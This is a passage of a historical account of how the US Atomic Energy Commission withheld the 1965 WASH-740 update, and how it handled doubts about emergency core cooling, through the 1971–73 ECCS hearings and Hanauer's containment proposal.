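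Until March 17 the five commissioners knew nothing about the update's progress or the problems it was causing. By the time Beck briefed them, the drafts were largely complete and the AEC would soon have to submit something to the Joint Committee. The commissioners feared that the worst-case figures would seriously slow the growth of nuclear power, but they also feared that Price-Anderson would expire. They also knew that people outside the AEC and Brookhaven had heard about the drafts. They were inclined to accept Vann's idea of a short letter, and Beck wrote one for them.

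Brookhaven and the AEC staff had therefore made some of the most important choices before the commissioners were involved. Brookhaven had dropped its estimates of deaths and injuries early on, and in December the staff had agreed to keep the cost of an accident out of the main report. The commissioners still had the authority to restore these estimates, but nobody was offering them a version with the figures in it.

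Commissioner John Palfrey changed his mind after the briefing and urged his colleagues to publish. He was a lawyer who had worked on the AEC's legal staff from 1947 to 1950 and then taught at Columbia University. In 1956 he had helped direct a study for the Atomic Industrial Forum on why nuclear power needed government insurance, so he was not an opponent of Price-Anderson.

Palfrey made his argument on March 25. The AEC was considering whether to license reactors in cities, which implied that it trusted their safety systems. At the same time, it was telling Congress that manufacturers and utilities still needed protection from the cost of a catastrophe. Palfrey said this amounted to saying that the risk was "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to bear. He warned that it would look even worse if the AEC also delayed, rewrote or withheld the Brookhaven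 study.

The AEC could have partly answered Palfrey by pointing out that a company can reasonably refuse to risk bankruptcy over a very unlikely event, and that a government can spread the loss more widely than any private insurer. But people living near a plant risked ruin too, along with injury or death. To judge whether that was fair, they would have needed to know how large the damage could be.

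On April 21 Beck told the steering committee that the Commission was still considering two options. The "Long Form" consisted of the full drafts on probability and consequences. The "Short Form" was a brief letter from Brookhaven describing its findings in general terms, together with the letter Beck had written for the Commission to send to the Joint Committee. Both options already left out Brookhaven's damage figures.

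In the end the commissioners rejected both and chose a two-page letter with even less information than the Short Form. Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, discussed it with Holifield, showed him a draft and got his approval. He sent a slightly revised version on June 18, 1965, in time for the Joint Committee's hearings on the extension that month.

| Date | Version | Information about the damage |
|---|---|---|
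| December 1964 | Beck's plan for two reports | A summary in words, with figures in a separate report several months later |
| January 1965 | Brookhaven's draft on consequences | No less than in 1957, and "conceivably" substantially greater |
| Early 1965 | Vann's proposed statement | The study is incomplete, and the consequences "appear to be somewhat greater" |
| April 1965 | Long Form | The full drafts, without damage figures |
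| April 1965 | Short Form | Two letters in general terms |
| June 18, 1965 | Letter to the Joint Committee | Could be "substantially more" than in WASH-740 |

*Successive versions of what the AEC might tell Congress about the consequences of an accident.*

In the letter, Seaborg stressed that a catastrophe was very unlikely, though he would not rule one out. He said the consequences could be "substantially more" than in WASH-740. This was accurate and somewhat stronger than Vann's wording, but a reader could not tell whether it meant 50 percent more or a hundred times as much.

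Seaborg also wrote that major accidents had become "still more remote" since 1957. The AEC had less evidence for this than for the claim about consequences. Beck and other experts believed it for reasons that included better safety equipment and more operating experience, but the statistical analysis the AEC had ordered was too weak to confirm it. In the letter, Seaborg presented a judgment about probability as a finding and left out the calculated damage.

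He concluded that both answers strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson. This solved the problem that had troubled the AEC since the previous autumn. Congress learned that an accident could be worse than it had thought, which supported the insurance, but opponents of nuclear power got no new number to quote. In August, the Joint Committee unanimously recommended a ten-year extension.

### Keeping the study out of the news

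The AEC also tried to keep people from learning that the drafts existed. Reporters for *Nucleonics*, an industry journal, had got Brookhaven scientists to admit that there was a study. When Ramey heard, he called the journal's editors and persuaded them to publish nothing about it. Industry groups had asked for the completed document, and the Commission agreed to tell them that it would not publish a final report.

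Beck had to explain the outcome to his steering committee, which had taken no part in the Commission's discussions. He described "a long series of complicated maneuvers and negotiations" to produce a document that all the responsible parties could accept. He also told the committee that the update had not been completed. This was largely because the AEC had decided not to finish it, and Walker judged Beck's statement technically accurate but less than candid.

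David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay reactor, knew about the update. Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech to the Atomic Industrial Forum in December 1964, before the AEC decided to keep it quiet. In August 1965 Pesonen asked Palfrey for a copy, but Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter to the Joint Committee instead. Pesonen wrote back that the letter did not seem to answer his request, and asked when the new study would be available. Palfrey replied that the AEC had reviewed the 1957 study but that "no new report is in existence or contemplated."

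Pesonen wanted to know what had happened to the study Palfrey had announced. The reply gave him no idea that Brookhaven had spent months on it and drafted its findings, though one could defend that sentence on the ground that a set of drafts is not a report. In March Palfrey had argued for publication, but by late summer he was giving misleading answers about the study. Walker thinks that Palfrey and Beck accepted the Commission's decision with mixed feelings. Having accepted it, they could hardly describe the drafts openly, because the AEC would then have found it very difficult to withhold them.

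In an October 1965 article in *The Nation*, Pesonen reviewed the findings of WASH-740, described the industry's objections to publishing the new results, and concluded that the AEC seemed to have "abandoned or suppressed" the update for the sake of public relations and the Price-Anderson extension. The AEC's own records later largely confirmed his account. When the article prompted others to ask about the study, the AEC repeated what Palfrey had told Pesonen.

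The AEC and the coal lobby had meanwhile reached an unwritten understanding in the spring of 1965. AEC representatives would stop attacking coal-fired plants for polluting the air, and coal representatives would stop attacking nuclear power over safety. Coal association representatives had already asked about the relative costs of nuclear and coal-fired plants, and the commissioners discussed their questions in March. Palfrey said in May that nobody would benefit if the coal and atomic energy industries attacked each other.

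The coal lobby generally kept its side of the agreement. At the June hearings its representatives mentioned the update only once, in passing. They argued mainly that Price-Anderson was a "massive subsidy" and that it took away people's right to sue plant owners for damages beyond the insured amount.

Walker found no clear evidence that the AEC made the agreement with the update in mind. The timing suggests it may have, because Szawlewicz and others had worried about the coal lobby since the previous autumn. But the two industries had been attacking each other since at least 1963, and both had reason to want a truce even without a new accident study. At the least, the agreement made the study easier to withhold, because the opponents the AEC feared most had promised not to raise the subject of safety. The nuclear industry, in turn, had agreed to say less in public about the hazards of coal.

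### How the drafts became public

When the AEC withheld the update in 1965, Pesonen could ask for a copy but had no practical way to force the agency to give him one. Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, and from 1967 anyone could request a federal agency's records and sue if it refused. The Act has exemptions, including one for internal memoranda, and an agency can argue that this exemption covers unfinished drafts.

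The AEC turned down requests for the update from opponents of nuclear power and then from Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska. Gravel was harder to ignore, and Wellock recounts that the AEC offered him a new revision of WASH-740 instead. In early 1971 it assigned this new study to a few people on its regulatory staff, with a budget of about $200,000. The regulators were busy with dozens of license applications and made no progress. The AEC revived the idea in 1972 as the much larger Reactor Safety Study.

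The Nuclear Information and Resource Service wrote in the newsletter *Nuclear Monitor* (2007) that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had challenged the AEC on reactor safety, forced the update's release through a Freedom of Information request in 1973, eight years after the AEC withheld it. The claim about who made the request rests on this one account, written 34 years later by a committed opponent of nuclear power. It is plausible, but less certain than the history of the drafting, which Walker reconstructed from the AEC's records.

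The same newsletter article says the update was finished in 1965 and found that an accident could kill up to 45,000 people. But Brookhaven had dropped its casualty estimates early in the project, and the AEC never completed the report. The mistake is understandable and partly the AEC's fault. If the agency had published even the Long Form, readers would have had an official version with no estimate of deaths. Because it published nothing, people later had to work out the study's conclusions from its working papers, and an abandoned estimate became the best-known result.

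By 1980 outsiders could cite individual documents from the update. In a Freedom of Information request that June, the journalist Karl Grossman (1980) asked the NRC for a page he identified as "Document 136, WASH-740 update." It was a letter to Szawlewicz from an official at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization. The letter was dated April 13, 1965, about a week before Beck described the Long Form and the Short Form.

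On November 10, 1974, the *New York Times* published a report by David Burnham about the AEC's internal files. The next day Ruth Caplan (1974), who led an environmental group in Oswego, New York, wrote to the AEC's director of regulation about it. Oswego is eight miles from Nine Mile Point, where a utility wanted to add to the two existing nuclear plants. As Caplan understood the article, the AEC had suppressed the revised WASH-740 because publishing it would have hurt plans for the reactors at Nine Mile Point and Oyster Creek. She asked the agency to hold hearings near Oswego on the safety questions it raised and to rescind the operating license of one of the plants.

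The motive she describes is possible, since the commissioners decided an appeal about Oyster Creek on May 6, 1965, while still considering what to do with the update. But the evidence in Walker's history points to a broader fear that the figures would damage the prospects of nuclear power in general. The distinction hardly mattered to Caplan, because utilities had built two reactors near her town and she had just learned from a newspaper that the agency responsible for their safety had held back an estimate of what an accident could do.

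The disclosure came at a bad time for the AEC. Walker suggests that the agency would have found it difficult in 1965 to explain to the public why Brookhaven had assumed the worst and how uncertain its numbers were, but that it risked having to do so later under much more awkward circumstances. The *Times* report appeared in November 1974, after Congress had passed the law that would abolish the agency and while the government was preparing to carry it out, so the report cannot have caused the split.

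### Whether this was suppression

The AEC almost certainly held the estimates back deliberately. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service calls this a cover-up. Walker is more sympathetic to the agency, but he also writes that it decided to "suppress" the worst-case figures. Wellock points out that the update was unpublished but "not secret," and the study's existence was well known in the nuclear industry and to some of the industry's opponents. But Brookhaven had left the damage figures out of the drafts that Beck sent to industry reviewers, so those figures were still secret.

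Critics such as Pesonen emphasize the industry's influence, with good reason. The AEC showed drafts to the industry's trade association and asked its advice on what to publish, while telling a member of the public that no report existed. The commissioners were at first inclined to do roughly what Vann had suggested. But AEC officials had wanted a less alarming study even before anyone in the industry saw a draft, and the industry's complaints strengthened a reluctance they already had. Szawlewicz and his colleagues were discussing how to limit the damage from the study in the autumn of 1964, and in December Beck proposed taking the figures out of the main report, a month before he met with Vann's committee.

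Walker calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised." He thinks the AEC had good reason to fear that its opponents would exploit the figures, and he considers its decision to withhold them probably inevitable. He blames it more for consulting the industry while keeping the public uninformed, and for misleading people about whether the study existed. In his view, the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its work as a regulator. But he argues that scientists and engineers lost little by not seeing the study, because Brookhaven had made no breakthrough in method or knowledge and had mostly confirmed that an accident would be worse in a large reactor than in a small one.

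That seems right for scientists, but Congress had asked for the study to help it decide about insurance. Damage of $17 billion was about thirty times the $560 million that the Act provided, and Congress left the total unchanged when it extended the program. The missing figure might not have changed the vote, since Congress had passed the original Act in 1957 with little debate, despite a published estimate far above the coverage. But a legislator who wanted to argue in 1965 for more coverage, or for fewer reactors near cities, lacked the number that would have helped most.

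Downes's conclusion that everything depended on engineered safeguards also mattered. It was not new to the engineers who designed those safeguards, but nobody had yet shown that emergency cooling would work in a large reactor. If the AEC had published the study with that conclusion, outsiders would have had reason to ask for proof in 1965, before utilities ordered dozens of larger plants.

It is harder to say how much of this the dual mandate explains. Any agency might hesitate to release an alarming estimate that rests on weak data and that people are likely to quote without its qualifications. Even an agency that only regulated reactors would have had reason to worry that the estimates might lead people to question licenses it had already granted. Beck, who proposed separating the figures from the main report, was himself a regulator, so the promoters did not simply overrule the safety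 staff.

A later case supports this more general explanation. According to *Nuclear Monitor*, the NRC did not at first release the results of a 1981 study of accident consequences that it had commissioned from Sandia National Laboratories. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Representative Edward Markey forced it to disclose them in 1982. If that account is accurate, a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power also withheld frightening numbers, though only for about a year.

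Other parts of the story are difficult to explain without the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power. Officials responsible for fostering the industry helped oversee an estimate of how dangerous its reactors could be. The commissioners weighed the figures against the growth of nuclear power because they were responsible for that growth. They also needed Congress to extend Price-Anderson, whereas a body that only regulated safety could have handed over the estimates and left Congress to decide. The agreement with the coal lobby is the clearest example, because an agency concerned only with reactor safety would have had little reason to bargain with a competing industry over which hazards each would mention in public.

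## How the AEC handled doubts about emergency cooling

From 1966 the AEC could no longer count on the containment to hold if a large reactor's core melted. The emergency core cooling system became the main protection against disaster, although nobody had tested one in a working reactor.

### Why larger reactors depended on emergency cooling

The change began during the review of a third reactor that Commonwealth Edison had applied to build at Dresden. It was identical to one the AEC had already approved there, and a member of the ACRS predicted "a very easy time." Then the committee asked what would happen if the core melted. Neither the utility nor General Electric, the plant's designer, had a good answer. Westinghouse did not have one either for the second reactor at Indian Point.

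Larger cores gave off more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged containment buildings in proportion. Steam therefore had less room to expand, which made dangerous pressures more likely. The reviewers worried most about what engineers called the China syndrome, in which molten fuel would burn through the reactor vessel and the concrete floor and keep sinking, as if toward the other side of the Earth. The fuel might also cause a steam explosion if it fell into water.

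General Electric and Westinghouse were both relying on the reactor core not melting. General Electric had no way to deal with a melted core, but agreed to add a second kind of emergency cooling at Dresden. Westinghouse offered to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the reactor vessel at Indian Point, though it did not consider the device proven.

The ACRS decided to approve the two plants and send the AEC a strongly worded letter. The committee wanted more reliable emergency cooling and designs that could withstand a meltdown if the cooling failed, both within about two years. On September 8, 1966, the commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. They feared the public would misunderstand it, and some people near Indian Point already opposed the new reactor. Seaborg offered to set up a task force instead. Some ACRS members protested that they had agreed to approve the plants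 only because the letter would go out, but the committee gave way and sent a milder list of research topics in October.

The regulatory staff also thought the ACRS was exaggerating the urgency. The two disagreed partly about where to build reactors. The ACRS was willing to consider sites near cities if the plants were safer, so it wanted better designs soon. The staff opposed such sites for the foreseeable future and relied more on distance for safety. Unlike the ACRS, the staff also had to consider the cost and delay that new requirements would impose on an industry the AEC was trying to build up.

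### The Ergen report

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory and a former ACRS member, chaired the task force. Of its other eleven members, six came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutes that the AEC funded. In December 1966 Ergen told the ACRS that this membership might make the final report too optimistic.

The AEC had asked for a report in about two months, but the task force took a year. Its members agreed that the containment would probably fail if the core melted, but disagreed about whether anyone knew enough to rely on emergency cooling. Ergen and a minority thought many of the draft's conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact" and considered writing a dissent. They dropped the idea after the others agreed to some changes.

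The AEC then asked for its own changes. Commissioner Ramey worried that certain passages, read alone, would alarm people needlessly. At the regulatory staff's urging, the task force put more emphasis on how carefully engineers designed reactors, how unlikely a severe accident was, and why readers should not take its accident scenarios out of context. These additions made the report more reassuring but did not change its main finding.

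The task force found that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, existing knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that the containment would hold. Molten fuel could get through it within a few hours to a few days. The task force nevertheless wrote that the AEC could place "sufficient reliance" on existing cooling systems, citing small laboratory experiments. It wanted more research on emergency cooling, but only a small effort on designs that could survive a meltdown.

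The Ergen task force said that an accident could itself make a hole in the containment, which was in one respect more disturbing than the withheld update of WASH-740. In that update, Brookhaven had assumed a hole that could have been there by chance, such as a door left open.

The AEC published the report in October 1967 but made it hard to notice. The staff had drafted several press releases, including one with a full summary. The commissioners chose the least informative, which described the study as "of great value to the Commission" and gave none of its findings. The AEC also withdrew the report's WASH number, which made copies harder to order. The agency could truthfully say it had published the report, but few people outside the industry had reason to look for it.

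Some specialists who read the report were dissatisfied. The regulatory staff thought the task force had been too optimistic about emergency cooling, because existing tests did not cover the subject adequately. In February 1968 the ACRS complained to Seaborg that the report contained little about new designs, the question that had led to the task force.

### Who controlled the research

The regulators needed experiments to settle these doubts, but Milton Shaw's Division of Reactor Development and Technology decided which ones to pay for. Shaw was an engineer from the Navy's reactor program. His main assignment was the fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it consumes and which the commissioners and the Joint Committee considered the future of nuclear power. The regulatory staff could ask him for research on ordinary water-cooled reactors but could not order it. When the staff joined the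 ACRS in asking for a study of designs that could survive a meltdown, Shaw's division ignored the request.

The most important experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, which would use a 50-megawatt reactor that the AEC was building in Idaho. The original plan was to drain the coolant and study what happened as the core melted. In 1967 the AEC decided to test instead whether emergency cooling would prevent the melting. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, would begin with small, electrically heated models and use the results to improve computer programs that predicted how a reactor would behave. It would then break a pipe on the LOFT reactor while the core was hot to check the predictions. Phillips scheduled the first tests with a nuclear core for May to December 1971, but by early 1970 they had been delayed to late 1974.

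Shaw blamed the delay in building LOFT on poor management at Phillips. Idaho National Laboratory gives the opposite view, common among scientists at the site, that Shaw had caused the delay himself. He insisted on building LOFT to strict quality standards, and they asked why rules meant to protect a submarine's crew should apply to a short-lived experiment. Shaw reasonably answered that a defective valve or weld could ruin an expensive test. The AEC had also found serious faults in Phillips's management. But the 1967 redesign, which both the regulators and Shaw's division wanted, nearly halted construction for two years, so neither side's explanation accounts for the whole delay.

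AEC spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors also fell, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. The White House was cutting budgets to pay for the Vietnam War and new social programs, and Shaw gave a growing share of what remained to the breeder. Spending on breeder safety rose from $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 to $7 million in 1970. The commissioners supported Shaw's priorities. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) cites a finding by Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, that from 1965 through 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5 percent, of the safety research money Congress had provided.

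The Bureau of the Budget asked the AEC why it needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC could not easily answer without admitting that some important safety claims remained unproven. It replied that most of its licenses so far were only construction permits, and that it would have to resolve many issues before the plants could run. That made the research urgent, because construction was continuing while the tests fell further behind.

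Reactor manufacturers doubted that the research was necessary. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force, complained in 1967 that the AEC spent too much time on accidents with only a remote chance of happening. He later objected to studying a large pipe that snaps in two instantly, because "things don't break that way." Manufacturers also pointed out that LOFT was much smaller than a commercial plant and would finish too late to influence designs already on order. These criticisms were fair, but the companies also refused to take over more of the work. Without that research, they could offer little direct evidence that emergency cooling would work in a real accident.

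The ACRS wanted more research, and sooner. Raymond Fraley, its executive secretary, wrote in March 1967 that nobody could say how much safety margin the new plants had: "Hopefully there is considerable margin but this has yet to be proven." Some members doubted that LOFT was the best use of the money, and the committee did not want it to crowd out work on melted cores. The regulatory staff took a middle position, considering the plants basically sound and continuing to issue permits, but wanting test results before anyone applied to operate the first of the new plants.

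### The semiscale tests

In November and December 1970 the Idaho researchers ran four "semiscale" tests on one of the small models meant to prepare for LOFT. By then the Idaho Nuclear Corporation had replaced Phillips as the main contractor. The model had an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers let the hot water escape through a simulated break (the "blowdown") and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. In February 1971 the company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant."

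That same month the AEC adopted new general design rules. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), one of them required every water-cooled reactor to have a system that provided "abundant emergency core cooling."

The semiscale model was a poor copy of a commercial reactor. It had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core without passing the break. Its small size also exaggerated the effect of hot metal on the water. A vessel one-tenth as wide has ten times as much wall surface per liter, so the metal can boil a much larger share of the incoming water and produce more steam to push the rest away. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a full-size plant.

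But engineers had used computer programs to predict what would happen in the model, and the predictions were wrong. The AEC and the manufacturers were relying on similar programs to show that emergency cooling would work in plants too large to test. Primack and von Hippel point out that the failure mainly cast doubt on the calculations. A scientist who worked on the experiments said his group felt fairly sure that it could flood a real core, but could not say how large the safety margin was.

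Meanwhile, researchers at Oak Ridge had found problems with the fuel. Reactor fuel sits in thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. When the tubes overheat, they can swell and block the water flowing between them. Industry tests had suggested that they would swell by at most 60 percent, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that they could swell by more than 100 percent. Hot zirconium also reacts with steam and becomes brittle, and if the tubes shatter, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot cool. Manufacturers said this would not happen below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). The Oak Ridge group found serious brittleness after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F.

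Harold Price, the director of regulation, asked a task force of senior staff to review the problem. Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer who had chaired the ACRS and now advised Price, led the task force. He soon learned that the Idaho contractor was about to lay off eight of the twelve people doing this research because Shaw's division had run short of money. The contractor had also dismantled the model to make way for a better one, and had no money to reassemble it. Hanauer asked Andrew Pressesky, Shaw's deputy for nuclear safety, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" Pressesky told him about the fuel tests.

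The AEC tried to keep the test results inside the agency while it decided what to do. It did not tell the Joint Committee, which the law required it to keep fully informed, until two committee members heard about the tests on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg then wrote to the committee's chairman, Senator John Pastore, that safety margins "may not be as large as those predicted previously." The committee released the letter, and on May 26, 1971, the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Critics asked for a halt to licensing. Edward David, President Nixon's science adviser, asked Seaborg whether the AEC's safety research was adequate.

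### Rules written before the review was finished

The commissioners announced interim criteria for emergency cooling on June 19, 1971, before Hanauer's task force had finished its technical report, and published them on June 29. The criteria required that, after a loss of coolant, the cladding get no hotter than 2,300°F (1,260°C), that no more than 1 percent of it react with water or steam, and that cooling take effect before the cladding became brittle. A utility had to show by calculation that its plant met these limits. The AEC also told manufacturers to assume that all emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost, as in the semiscale tests.

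The commissioners were under pressure to act quickly. More than fifty plant applications were under review, and some regions were short of electricity. The Joint Committee was about to open hearings on slow licensing, and the AEC's licensing board members were to meet at the end of June. On June 4 Nixon had endorsed the breeder reactor as the country's best hope for clean energy, so a public argument about reactor safety also threatened his energy program. Walker concludes that the AEC issued the criteria so quickly mainly for political reasons, since on technical grounds it could have waited for more tests.

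Primack and von Hippel call the criteria "remarkably convenient for the nuclear industry," because every operating plant and every plant up for a license could meet them, though some only by running at lower power. The estimated reduction was 7 or 8 percent at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point 2. The manufacturers considered the criteria reasonable, while Shaw thought them too strict. The ACRS generally approved, provided the AEC made clear that they were temporary.

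The Union of Concerned Scientists did not accept them. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, led the group's challenge. The group had entered the licensing case for the Pilgrim reactor near Plymouth, Massachusetts, and in July 1971 it published a report on the semiscale tests that made the national television news. To estimate the harm a failure could cause, its scientists scaled up the WASH-740 figures to a modern reactor. They calculated that on a night with little mixing in the air, the radioactive cloud could kill people 75 miles downwind.

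In October the group criticized the interim criteria themselves, particularly the AEC's assumption in its calculations that the core would keep its shape. The Oak Ridge tests had suggested that the fuel might swell and burst hundreds of degrees below the permitted temperature. The AEC had stopped funding those tests in June. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge wrote to headquarters that he was "astounded," because nobody really knew what would happen in a core after a loss of coolant. Cottrell did not routinely assume the worst, and six years earlier he had thought Brookhaven's accident estimates too pessimistic.

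Ford, Kendall and a colleague visited Oak Ridge in November and found that its experts shared many of their doubts. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's data that about 85 percent of the fuel rods could swell enough to block 70 to 100 percent of the nearby water channels. An Oak Ridge official told Shaw that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of their accuracy.

### What the AEC's own experts said

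Opponents were now raising emergency cooling in one licensing case after another. On November 26, 1971, the AEC ordered a single national hearing. The following month, the board for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to grant a license. The hearing opened in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities, and sixty citizens' groups that called themselves the Consolidated National Intervenors. AEC employees made up the hearing board, and the five commissioners would make the final decision.

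The intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue for internal documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the commissioners released most of them. The papers showed that the AEC's staff had disagreed about the interim criteria before the agency issued them. On June 1, 1971, Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that analyzed how reactor systems performed, and his deputy Robert Colmar had objected to the whole approach. They argued that the computer programs were too uncertain to be a clear basis for licensing. At the hearing Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and said reactors should run at reduced power until there were better experiments.

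Norman Lauben, who had served on Hanauer's task force, raised his hand when Cherry asked whether any member could not personally support the official testimony. He explained that a 20 percent change in one variable could make the difference between a system that passed and one that failed to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that 20 percent was within the uncertainty of the measurements. Hanauer maintained that the criteria were cautious enough but admitted that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

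Several witnesses from the laboratories were just as doubtful. Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel experiments the AEC had stopped, said many colleagues shared his concerns, and read out twenty-eight names. The intervenors produced a letter in which Cottrell told AEC headquarters that Oak Ridge was not certain the criteria would give reasonable assurance of effective cooling. One of Cottrell's superiors had asked for the letter back, saying it was only a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not.

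Most of the witnesses were saying that the calculations could not yet show that emergency cooling would succeed, but their doubts did not prove that it would fail. A regulator could reasonably have licensed plants despite this uncertainty, because a large pipe break was very unlikely and an operator could reduce power to increase the safety margin. But the AEC had told the public that the criteria would provide adequate protection, and many of its best-informed specialists were not sure that it had the evidence to say so.

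### How doubts failed to reach the commissioners

Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for Aerojet Nuclear, by then the Idaho contractor, testified that Shaw's office reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication. The office had made Aerojet remove almost everything about what the semiscale tests meant for real cooling systems. Cherry asked Shaw whether his office was censoring the reports. Shaw answered that it was, in the sense Cherry seemed to intend. He thought contractors' reports should contain facts and not speculation. Haire said the changes inhibited open discussion and had nothing to do with technical disagreements. He believed that Shaw's division wanted to avoid answering questions from the public about nuclear safety, and said Pressesky had told him so.

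Shaw's position was unsound because the AEC had paid for the tests to learn whether emergency cooling would work. Researchers who discussed that question were not guessing about matters outside their work. If they could not discuss it in their reports, the regulators and outside engineers who depended on those reports would get the measurements but not the researchers' judgment of what they meant.

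Several people who spoke openly also changed jobs. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his position after he testified and went to work on "program development." The company denied punishing him, but its president had warned that it could not guarantee the job of anyone whose comments damaged its relationship with the AEC. These events don't prove retaliation in any particular case, but they would have made other employees more cautious. An Aerojet engineer who had written one of the AEC's accepted programs for predicting fuel temperatures later quit to work with the Union of Concerned Scientists. He wrote that he could not express his concerns freely at the company.

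The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, wanted the witnesses to be frank, so he telephoned Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, to ask that the laboratory's staff give their full views. Weinberg agreed, but complained that the AEC should have consulted the laboratories when it wrote the criteria, not only when it needed testimony to defend them. He also said he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. By April Schlesinger was asking his staff why the scientific basis of the criteria was in doubt after they had assured him it was sound.

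Shaw was a poor witness. He testified that the criteria were adequate and that no important data were missing, and he took full responsibility for his written statement. Ford then asked him whether a heat transfer formula in the criteria described steady conditions or the rapidly changing conditions of an accident. Shaw could not say, and he could not name any document he had consulted. The trade paper *Nucleonics Week*, which was not hostile to the industry, reported that the intervenors had "verbally floored" him. Although a senior official need not know every formula in a technical rule, Shaw's failure to answer mattered because he was contradicting the researchers who had produced much of the evidence he vouched for.

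The regulatory staff defended the hearing in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). By April 1973 the hearing had lasted 122 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and the intervenors had questioned witnesses on more than 50 of those days. The staff had called twelve witnesses from Oak Ridge and Aerojet, some of whom disagreed with the staff's position, and had made its own dissenters' views available. It had also handed over tens of thousands of pages, including internal memos it believed it could legally have withheld. Cherry's threat to sue had helped bring about this release, but the AEC had still disclosed far more than it had about the WASH-740 update.

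The staff's account omits some of the limits on the hearing. The intervenors could not subpoena people or documents. They could send written questions to the ACRS but could not question its members in person, although the committee had given Schlesinger a *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) just before the hearing began. The AEC also barred any discussion of the causes or likelihood of a loss of coolant. The staff argued that the rule assumed such an accident and concerned only whether the cooling system could control it. Excluding these subjects kept an already enormous hearing manageable, but neither side could weigh the doubts about the cooling system against the small chance of needing it.

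### The final criteria

In its concluding statement the regulatory staff proposed somewhat stricter rules, and the commissioners adopted most of them on December 28, 1973.

| | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Damage to cladding from steam | Must cool before it becomes brittle | No more than 17 percent of the thickness may oxidize at any point |
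| Swelling and bursting of fuel rods | No explicit requirement | Calculations must include the effects |

*Main changes in the AEC's requirements for emergency cooling.*

Kendall called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic," while most of the manufacturers thought even the interim rules too strict. Kendall's criticism seems too harsh, because the oxidation limit and the new rules on swelling dealt with problems that the Oak Ridge researchers had identified. Zirconium can become brittle even at a moderate temperature if it stays there long enough, so a temperature limit alone could not prevent it. But Kendall's main objection still stood, because the new rules required better calculations and nobody had yet checked such calculations against a loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor.

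In the autumn of 1972, while the hearing on emergency cooling was still in progress, the AEC told its licensing boards to disregard the dispute and proceed with seventeen new plants. The agency said the country needed the electricity and the plants were safe enough. The intervenors felt betrayed, because they had agreed to argue the issue nationally instead of plant by plant. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to close or reduce the power of twenty plants that critics considered unsafe.

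Shaw lost control of the research before the AEC issued the final rule. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, where Oak Ridge is located, had proposed in May 1972 to take safety research away from Shaw's division, but Schlesinger and senior members of the Joint Committee defended Shaw. Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, succeeded Schlesinger as chairman in early 1973. That May she moved research on the safety of ordinary reactors into a separate division under Herbert Kouts, a former ACRS chairman. Shaw resigned within weeks. Primack and von Hippel repeat a trade-press report that safety researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets."

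### Hanauer's proposal on containments

During the hearing, Hanauer raised a separate doubt about the last barrier, the containment building. General Electric's reactors, and some from Westinghouse, used pressure-suppression containment, which condenses the steam released by a pipe break. General Electric's design sends the steam through a pool of water, while Westinghouse's uses large beds of ice. Because most of the steam condenses, the building can be smaller and cheaper than a "dry" containment, which has to be big and strong enough to hold all the steam.

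The design fails if steam gets around the pool. A draft review that Hanauer (1971) sent to colleagues defines this "bypass" as a path into the air space above the water that does not go through the water. The uncondensed steam would raise the pressure in a building that its designers had made small because they assumed the steam would condense.

In *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (September 20, 1972), Hanauer told senior regulators that these designs had some safety advantages but the disadvantages were "preponderant." He recommended that the AEC discourage them and stop accepting them in new construction permit applications after a date it would choose. He did not ask for any existing plant to be shut down.

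Joseph Hendrie, a senior official in reactor licensing, answered five days later in a note to John O'Leary, the director of licensing. Hendrie (1972) found the idea attractive in some ways, because dry containments were simpler and bypass could not occur in them. But he wrote that the whole nuclear field, including the regulatory staff and the ACRS, had accepted pressure suppression. He warned that reversing that policy, "particularly at this time, could well be the end of nuclear power." The reversal would cast doubt on plants already running and might make others under review impossible to license.

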